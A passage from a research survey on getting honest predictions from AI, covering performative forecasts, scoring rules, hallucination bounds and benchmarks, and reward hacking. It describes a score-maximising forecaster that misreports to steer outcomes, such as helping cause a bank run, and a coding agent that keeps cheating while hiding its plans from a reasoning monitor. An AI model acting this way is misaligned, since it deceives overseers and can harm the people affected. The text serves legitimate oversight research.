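A test can do better if the overseer knows something about the process. Suppose the events are independent and all have the same unknown probability, which the forecaster must state in advance. The forecaster passes if the observed frequency over 10,000 events is within one percentage point of its answer. A forecaster who knows the probability passes at least 95% of the time. One who guesses can't guarantee more than about a 2% chance of passing, because a guess can be close enough to only about one of the fifty values 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 99%.

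Pomatto proves that such a test exists if and only if some weighted average of the processes the overseer permits is very different from every one of those processes. In the example, averaging all the coins gives a forecaster who starts at 50% and learns from the outcomes, which no single coin resembles. The test passes a forecaster if the observed sequence was more probable under its forecast than under this average. Pomatto also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given risk of rejecting the truth, some test of this form is at least as hard to manipulate as any other.

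Restricting the set of permitted processes prevents manipulation only if it excludes enough of them. Suppose the set also includes processes in which someone first draws the coin's probability at random. A forecaster who knows such a process would honestly start at 50% and learn as it goes. The test has to pass that forecaster, and an ignorant one can imitate its forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that manipulation remains possible for this larger set, and for any other set that is closed under averaging and taking limits.

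Comparing several forecasters also helps. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that compares the probabilities two forecasters assigned to the observed outcomes. If one forecaster knows the true process, the test can identify that forecaster with any desired reliability after a fixed number of events. But if neither knows the process, both can pass a comparative test with false forecasts, even without coordinating.

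## Can an overseer get honest predictions when predictions change outcomes?

The forecasters in the last section could misreport their beliefs, but their forecasts could not change the events they predicted. Many real forecasts do change events. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank becomes more likely to fail. A forecast of heavy traffic can turn out wrong because drivers who hear it take other roads. Forecasts that change the probability of the event they predict are called performative predictions. They undermine proper scoring rules, the standard way to reward honest forecasts.

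### Why proper scoring rules reward honesty

A 2007 theorem by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery describes all proper scoring rules in terms of convex functions, whose graphs never curve downwards. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the reported probability and q the probability the forecaster believes. A scoring rule is proper exactly when the forecaster's expected score has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p)

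for some convex function G with slope G′.

The right-hand side is the height at q of the line that touches G at p. Because G is convex, this line never rises above it, so the expected score cannot exceed G(q). An honest report, p = q, reaches G(q), and if G is strictly convex, no other report does. Conversely, under any scoring rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line in q. If the rule is proper, an honest forecaster's expected score at each q is the highest value of any of these lines, so it is a convex function of q.

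The quadratic score comes from G(p) = p² + (1 − p)². It pays 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

G(q) − 2(p − q)².

G(q) measures how predictable the event is, from 0.5 for a coin flip to 1 for a certainty. The other term is a penalty for misreporting. A forecaster who cannot affect q controls only the penalty and does best by making it zero. But if the report affects q, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable.

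### A forecast that pays for being wrong

Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported p. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is correct once made. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because a forecaster who reports anything else is stating a probability it does not believe.

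Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.6, but the quadratic score keeps rising beyond it.

| Report | Probability after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The forecaster raises the predictability term from 0.52 to 0.68 by reporting 1 instead of 0.6, and incurs a penalty of only 0.08. It tells the overseer that the event is certain when its probability is 80%, and its report makes the event 20 percentage points more likely than an honest report would.

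The distortion is smaller when the prediction has less influence on the outcome. If f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, the fixed point is again 0.6, but the best report is about 0.63, which makes the true probability about 0.61.

When there are several fixed points, the score can also favour a bad outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a bank run after a newspaper's AI reports p is

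f(p) = p − 1.5·(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Under the quadratic score, the 10% and 90% forecasts each earn 0.82. The highest-scoring report is that a run is certain, which makes its probability 94.6% and earns 0.892. A forecaster that only maximizes its score would therefore help cause the run, even though an honest forecast of 10% would have kept the bank fairly safe.

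### How large is the distortion?

As p increases, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(p)·(f(p) − p) + G′(p)·f′(p),

where G″ is the curvature of G. The first term pushes the report towards the true probability. The second is the reward for influence. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so an honest report between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if G′ or f′ happens to be zero there.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some influence makes a different report score better, even if that influence is weak enough to leave only one fixed point. They also show that if the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is an optimal report.

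The same formula limits the error. If the probability changes by at most L per unit of change in the report, the best report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L·|G′(p)|/G″(p).

For the quadratic score, the right-hand side is L·|p − ½|, so the error is at most L/2. The bound is smaller when G's curvature is large relative to its slope. With G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the overseer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

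Such a rule is hard to use. When L = 0.5, K must be 50 to keep the error within one percentage point. At that value, the same small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An AI trained on this score might learn little about events with probabilities near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. If there are several fixed points, the rule also favours either the highest or the lowest. The bank forecaster would announce a run under e^(Kp) and calm under e^(−Kp).

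With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is at least proportional to L. A rough argument shows why. Forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a surface above it. To keep the error small, the surface must curve sharply in every direction relative to its slope, including along its contour lines. Every contour line must then bend tightly, so none can be long. But one contour line has to divide the triangle into halves, which a short line cannot do.

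To see how large typical errors are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 cases with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear influence, using the quadratic score. The distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. These distances are between lists of five probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the errors above. The strength of the influence correlated only moderately with the error (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more. So an overseer who knows only that a forecaster has some influence can't say much about how far it will exaggerate. Real influence may also be very different from a random linear function.

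### Forecasts that guide a choice

Some performative questions have no honest answer. Suppose officials impose social distancing only when a forecast puts the chance of a wave of infections above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave is certain. Any forecast above 50% is then wrong because the wave won't come, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because it will.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends asking for a forecast for each action instead. "A wave without distancing, no wave with it" is correct whatever the officials do. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, a condition that can fail when the actions are described too loosely. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a professor asks about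 nearby restaurants, and a forecast that lunch at one of them will disappoint leads the professor to order something cheap there, so the forecast affects the lunch through the order as well as the choice of restaurant.

Conditional forecasts create another incentive to lie, because the overseer can only check the forecast for the action they take. Suppose project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 25% chance, and the overseer picks whichever looks more likely to succeed. If the forecaster is honest, the overseer picks A and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.5. If the forecaster says A has only a 20% chance and tells the truth about B, the overseer picks B and the expected score rises to 0.625, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

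Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if an overseer always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster reveals the best action and forecasts its outcome accurately. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general result for overseers who may respond to forecasts in any way. No ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant payment, ensures that honesty maximizes the forecaster's expected score for every possible response. For example, an overseer might choose an unpredictable action after an honest forecast and a predictable one after a slightly false forecast, so the false forecast could score higher.

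In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), the overseer chooses at random, giving every action some positive probability, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If the overseer takes B 1% of the time, the score for B is multiplied by 100. The 1% chance and the factor of 100 cancel, so the forecaster's expected total is the sum of its scores for both forecasts, however likely each action is. In the example, honesty earns 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125, and the lie about A earns 0.32 + 0.625 = 0.945.

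Chen and colleagues prove that an overseer can give a predictor a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has a positive probability of being taken. The overseer must therefore sometimes take actions that look terrible, which is unacceptable if one of them is releasing a dangerous system. Lowering the probability of these actions raises the largest payment the overseer might owe, and that payment grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

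**Rewarding good outcomes.** An overseer who can assign a value to each outcome can reward the forecaster in proportion to that value. The forecaster then expects the most reward when the best action is taken, but it may still misstate its probabilities. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a proper score that is too small to make changing the action worthwhile. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the added score is at most 0.2. Getting B chosen instead of A lowers the forecaster's expected reward for outcomes by 0.25, which is more than it could gain from the added score. The overseer must know a minimum gap between the values of any two actions and must value the outcomes correctly. Because the scheme rewards the forecaster for bringing about certain outcomes, a mistake in their values could give it a harmful goal.

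### Competition between forecasters

Hudson uses at least two forecasters, which avoids the need to value outcomes. Each forecaster's reward is its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. The overseer compares the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one.

If both forecasters are honest about the two projects, the overseer picks A and both get 0. If one says A has a 20% chance while the other honestly says 50%, the overseer still picks A, and the forecaster who lied loses 0.18. If both understate A's chances so that the overseer picks B, the more predictable project, they gain nothing because both get the higher score for B and the scores cancel. Either could earn 0.18 by telling the truth about A. Exaggerating B's chances doesn't help either, because the overseer then picks B, which exposes the exaggeration.

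Hudson proves that under zero-sum payment, the overseer takes the best action in every equilibrium and all forecasts about that action are accurate, though forecasts about other actions can still be somewhat wrong. Under Hudson's definitions, zero-sum payment is the only symmetric scheme with this guarantee, so it is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, a forecaster with private knowledge can gain by steering the overseer towards whatever it knows more about. Suppose two forecasters know that A has a 50% chance, but the first knows that B has a 45% chance while the second believes it has 10%. If the first reports 51% for B, the overseer picks B. The first forecaster's error is much smaller than its rival's, so it expects to gain about 0.24. If it had reported honestly, it would have gained 0, because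 the overseer would have picked A, where the two forecasts are equally good.

The assumption is more plausible for AI than for human experts, because two copies of one model would have similar knowledge. Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for eight possible actions, with training that rewarded the networks for influencing the choice. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but average accuracy over all actions fell sharply after an initial rise. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved, as did the simulated decision-maker's results. In one version, the competing forecasts came from the same network with different units randomly switched off, so they disagreed slightly. That version also removed manipulation a network had already learned, and did so faster than training in which forecasts had no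 influence. These results are encouraging, but randomly switching off units does not give one forecaster systematically better knowledge of particular actions.

### Penalising only the error

The quadratic score rewards predictability as well as accuracy, so an overseer could try to reward accuracy alone. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers audits whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the report and the true probability. Adding audits to a proper score reduces the distortion, but no finite penalty removes it unless the true probability is 0, ½ or 1. In the example with f(p) = 0.48 + 0.2p, where the accurate report is 0.6, the forecaster exaggerates by 3.3 percentage points without audits. Reducing this to one point requires an expected audit penalty of 1.4 times the squared distance between the report and 0.6, on top of an ordinary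 squared-error penalty.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and relying on the audit. The forecaster then has no reason to make events predictable. But the auditor must be able to tell how far a report is from the truth, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one.

The audit also targets the probability before the forecast has any effect, which may not be a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. In one of Chan's models, extreme forecasts push the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the initial probability is 90%, the audit rewards a report of 90%, but that report lowers the true probability to about 64%. The fixed point is about 78%.

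Boeken and colleagues show how to measure the error after the forecast has had its effect, if the overseer can observe several independent outcomes of the same forecast. With n outcomes, of which a share p̂ are positive, the penalty is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in p̂, so the expected penalty is exactly (f(p) − p)², even with only two outcomes. In the example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.04 and a report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0. The method suits a warning that appears on many similar days, but not a single election or bank run. It also gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point over another.

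### Training that ignores influence

When the forecaster is an AI system, the overseer can also change how training uses the score. The term G′(p)·f′(p) rewards influence. Training can omit this term by using a stop-gradient, which treats the event's probability as fixed when calculating how to adjust the forecast. The remaining term, G″(p)·(f(p) − p), moves the forecast towards the current true probability and is zero only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson analyse training objectives of this kind in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

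Repeated retraining has a similar effect. Each new model is trained on outcomes that followed the previous model's forecasts, and does not account for its own influence. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, forecasts that start at 0.2 move to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, approaching 0.6. Forecasts do not always converge. With f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining makes forecasts that start at 0.2 alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, while small steps lead to the fixed point at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market.

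These methods remove the reward for influencing outcomes only if no other part of the process rewards it. Suppose a company publishes forecasts from several models and keeps the one with the best score. In the example, a model that always reports 1 averages 0.60 and an honest one averages 0.52, so the company keeps the dishonest model even if no training step rewarded influence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rule this out with a condition called consequence-invariance, which says that neither training nor the choice between versions of a model may depend on what happens after its forecasts are deployed. Later outcomes may enter the dataset for a future model, but only as ordinary observations. Whether a model trained on a score pursues that score is a separate question.

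Recent experiments have studied forecasting and persuasion in language models separately. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to research and forecast questions from prediction markets, which reduced its calibration error by 31%. It did not test whether the model would try to influence events. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model with 3 billion parameters directly for persuasion. The model got better at changing another model's beliefs, and the skill carried over to models it had not trained against. These results suggest that language models can learn to forecast and to persuade, but not that rewarding accurate forecasts would teach a model to persuade.

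### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

An honest forecaster may still have more than one prediction to choose from. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that even an AI that only makes predictions could be free to choose which of several self-fulfilling prophecies to announce. Stop-gradient training gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one, but something must still determine which one it announces. In the bank example, repeated retraining ends at a forecast of 10% if it starts from 50% and at 90% if it starts from 70%, so the bank's fate would depend on an arbitrary starting value.

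An overseer can avoid the choice by asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the answer describes the wrong world, because somebody does read the forecast. This objection is strong when people want to know what will actually happen, but weaker when they want a warning. For example, an engineer deciding whether to stop an AI agent needs to know what the agent would do if nobody intervened.

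Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of fixed point to explicit rules outside the predictor that people can audit. Such a rule could select the fixed point with the lowest predicted harm, which for the bank is 10%. Heitzig instead proposes reporting a range set by a fixed rule, so that the forecaster has nothing to choose. In Heitzig's example, a startup has a 40% chance of success if its founder and investors get no forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. If announcing a range never has a stronger effect than announcing some single value within it, the rule gives a range from 10% to 40%. The 40% is the chance without a forecast, and the 10% is the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there.

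Under this rule, the forecaster no longer chooses which prediction to report, but its prediction still affects the outcome. After the announcement, the startup's chance of success is at most about 31%, although a forecast of 90% would also have been accurate. A variant of the rule reports a range that includes every fixed point, in this case 10% to 90%, which tells the founder very little. If people agree on which outcome is better, as they would for the bank, an audited rule that selects that outcome seems better than a neutral range.

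## Must a calibrated language model state falsehoods?

The forecasters in the last two sections reported probabilities, but a language model usually just gives an answer. When that answer is fluent, specific and false, researchers call it a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Theorems show that a model trained only to predict text must make some errors of this kind. These theorems don't extend to a finished product, which can decline to answer.

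### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the first bound. It applies to arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. The bound depends on the share of facts in the training data that appear only once.

This share estimates the chance that the next fact from the same source is missing from the training data. Suppose we draw n + 1 facts at random from that source. By symmetry, the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of draws whose fact appears exactly once among the n + 1. For large n, leaving out one draw hardly changes that share. So if 20% of the draws in the training data are facts that appear once, about 20% of the facts in further text from the source will be new.

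A base model, which has only learned to predict text, reproduces this pattern. If it is calibrated, it gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. But it cannot tell new facts from similar falsehoods, and the falsehoods are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to them. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n,

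where F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind, and n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

This bound is useless for birthdays. Each person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 300/364, or 82%, and it is subtracted from only 20%. The bound is useful for facts with many more false alternatives, such as the lunches.

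### From judging text to generating it

Kalai and colleagues prove a more general theorem that does cover birthdays. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and show that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model generates a text in E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on the question "Is it valid?". Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are random errors from E. The model itself acts as the classifier, and accepts a text if its probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|.
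- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. Take the false texts it accepts. The model generates each with a probability above 1/|E|, while each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. They therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
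2. Take the valid texts it rejects. Twice their share of the test is the total probability that the training distribution gives to rejected texts.
3. The model's own total for rejected texts differs from this by δ.
4. At most |V| of the rejected texts are valid, and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. Valid texts therefore account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, and errors make up the rest.

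Suppose a model writes statements of the form "X was born on D" about M people who come up equally often. It has learned the birthdays of 80% of them and guesses evenly among 365 dates for the others. Each guess has probability 1/(365M), just below the threshold of 1/(364M), so the classifier rejects every statement about the unfamiliar people, including the true ones. Those true statements make up 10% of the test, and δ is 0, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

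For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound based on facts seen once. If s is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples, then with 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ.

With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most s, apart from sampling error, so the bound is nearly the best possible for large N. The quantity s is a share of examples, not of people. If 100 people appear once and 40 people appear ten times each, s is 100/500, or 20%, although 71% of the people appear only once.

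Misclassification can also come from a model's limitations rather than from missing facts. A model that sees only the previous two words cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of". If "she" and "he" sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much data it is trained on.

### What "calibrated" means here

Calibration in earlier sections described stated probabilities, but in these theorems it describes how often the model generates different texts. The difference matters to an overseer who reads a model's stated confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model can answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error in the earlier sense.

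Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, pushes δ towards zero. Scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down together changes the training loss at a rate of exactly δ, so whenever δ is above zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss. Later training can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

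A model can avoid errors by giving up this kind of calibration. In the birthday example, suppose the model says "I don't know" wherever it would have guessed. Its error rate falls to zero, but it no longer names a date for one person in five. Its δ rises to 20%, because it gives all its probability to accepted texts, while the training distribution gives them only 80%. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to prevent errors, because the theorem still holds when the training text includes it.

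Kalai and colleagues therefore say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain.

The bounds also have little bearing on facts that appear repeatedly in text. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent books and articles, since most publications are mentioned in many places. Models have often invented them anyway, so other causes, such as limited capacity, must matter too. There is also no statistical reason for a model to make errors when it summarises a document it has been given, because a checker can compare the summary with the document.

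### Experiments with deliberate miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the first bound on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began by training simple models, each on 10,000 film records, to predict each item in a record from the item before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate could stay below the share of facts seen once.

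The researchers then trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one test, 28% of the facts appeared once. Two thirds of the way through training, they began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times each, which made the model overconfident about those examples. T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

Miao and Kearns say repeating examples did not harm accuracy, but they compare the model with itself just before the repetition. Without the repetition, its answers to direct questions kept improving slowly. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating them both early and late had almost no effect in any of the four models. The results support the direction of the theory, but they are too uneven to predict how the technique would affect a much larger model.

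### Validity against breadth

Repetition probably works by making a model return to facts it has learned well. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, in which case it makes fewer false statements partly because it says fewer different things.

Two papers study this trade-off in an abstract setting, where a generator sees a sequence of valid examples from an unknown language on a known list of candidates. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that the generator can always reach a point after which all its outputs are new and valid. In 2025, Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved that, for broad classes of languages, it cannot also produce the full range of valid outputs.

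A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the valid outputs are either all whole numbers or all whole numbers from −k upwards, for some unknown k of 0 or more. A generator that always picks a number larger than any it has seen is never wrong, but it never produces a new negative number.

Now suppose the generator must settle on exactly the valid set. An opponent shows it 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator stops producing negative numbers. The opponent then shows −1 and continues until the generator stops producing numbers below −1, and repeats this for each lower number. If the generator at some stage never narrows its range, it keeps producing numbers that may be invalid. If it narrows its range at every stage, the opponent ends up showing every integer, and the generator has repeatedly excluded valid numbers.

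One labelled error removes the conflict in this example. If the generator learns that −5 is invalid, only five candidates remain, and the smallest number it receives will eventually identify the right one. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) cites a similar result by Karbasi and colleagues, who showed that detecting hallucinations is impossible for a detector that learns only from correct examples but possible if experts also label errors.

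### Is hallucination control impossible?

Karpowicz's title suggests a much stronger result, but the revised paper proves a conditional one. It treats the parts of a model, such as attention heads (units that move information between words), as bidders in an auction. Each part has private knowledge, reports some of it, and makes or receives a payment. Karpowicz asks for four properties:

- Every part does best by reporting truthfully.
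- The payments add up to zero, which the paper calls semantic information conservation.
- No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- The answer is the best one that the reported knowledge allows.

The first proof uses a theorem on auctions by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. Truthfulness fixes each part's payment except for an amount that may depend only on the other parts' reports. With two parts, these amounts can balance the payments only if the sum they must cover equals a function of one report plus a function of the other.

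This is the additivity test from the exclusive-or example. Suppose both parts have the same fact, worth 1 to the answer. In the simplest version, the sum to cover is 0 if neither part reveals the fact and 1 if either or both do. Then D = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the payments cannot balance. If the parts have different facts, each worth 1, the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so D = 0 and the payments can balance. Karpowicz calls a shared fact contested. With more than two parts, a fact is contested only if all of them have it.

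Real models probably do not meet these conditions. Attention heads have no interests of their own and receive no payments, and training adjusts them together to reduce a single loss. Karpowicz acknowledges that independent private knowledge is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks, and leaves experiments to later work. Two other theorems replace the auction with different ways of accounting for confidence. In the theorem for a simplified transformer, the combined output always has more confidence than its parts supplied. But the size of this excess depends on how we divide the model into parts, even though the division does not change the model's output.

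The theorems do not show that any answer must be false. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer. In the paper's example, someone asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. That answer is true and uses what the model has learned. Karpowicz objects only that people may find it unsatisfying. An overseer could also give up balanced payments without accepting any false statements.

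The paper's result on evidence is more useful. Whether evidence supports an answer depends only on the answer and the evidence, and Karpowicz proves that a computer can check this under certain conditions. A supported answer can still be false if the evidence is wrong.

### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a base model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

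On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, 21.8% against 20.2%.

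Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4·3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 90% the expected score is +0.6, so it should answer.

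Exams have long used such penalties. Telling the model the penalty is new, and it lets the same model guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. The score shows only whether the model's confidence is above t, whereas a proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating the probability itself. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained language models with a reward that combines correctness with a proper scoring rule for stated confidence.

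### How often do frontier models abstain?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four frontier models, with and without a check in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The rates below follow from their published scores and are accurate to about one percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
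|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the check raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the check also raised accuracy slightly, but there the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

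The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but still not often enough. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them.

The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, a newer model, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on another test of factual knowledge. These add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate is presumably a share of the questions the model did not get right. If so, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. An overseer should check what each published hallucination rate is a percentage of before comparing them.

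A model that does well when a question states a penalty for wrong answers may not behave sensibly when no penalty is stated, and Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. An overseer therefore also needs to test the model on ordinary questions and count wrong answers and refusals separately.

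## Does a signal keep its meaning once a model is trained on it?

Developers can use a test to learn what a model does, or train the model to do well on it. These uses conflict because training can change how the test result relates to the behaviour the test was meant to reveal.

Suppose a coding agent cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs and writes down its plan to cheat in 180 of them. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and flags these 180 runs. Of the other 820, only 20 (2.4%) involve cheating, so a run without a flag is fairly trustworthy. The developer then penalises the agent for every flag until the flags stop. If the agent no longer cheats in the 180 runs, cheating has fallen to 2% of all runs. If it has only stopped writing down its plans, cheating is still at 20%. The monitor raises no flags in either case, so the developer can't use it to tell which has happened.

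The second outcome is reward hacking, in which a system finds an effective but unintended way to earn reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed, as here, from cases where the reward is reasonable but a bug in the training environment lets the system bypass the task. The boundary between the two is fuzzy.

### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a developer can safely train on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A true reward and a proxy are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

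J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Consider an agent that looks after a server, with a proxy that pays 1 for a repair and 0 for anything else.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Break the server | 0 | 0 |
| Call an engineer | 6 | 0 |
| Repair the server | 10 | 1 |

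The proxy gives the first two policies equal reward, but it never reverses the true order, so the rewards are unhackable on these three policies. They become hackable if we add a fourth policy that attempts a repair which works half the time and otherwise breaks the server. Its true reward is 5 and its proxy reward is 0.5. The attempt has a higher proxy reward than calling an engineer, but a lower true reward. Benchmarks that reward guessing have the same structure.

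Small tolerances don't help. An attempt with a 1% chance of success scores 0.01 on the proxy and calling an engineer scores 0, but their true rewards are 0.1 and 6. The harm depends on the agent's ability. An agent that can learn to repair the server every time will end up with the best policy, while one that never succeeds more than 50% of the time will keep making attempts when it should call for help.

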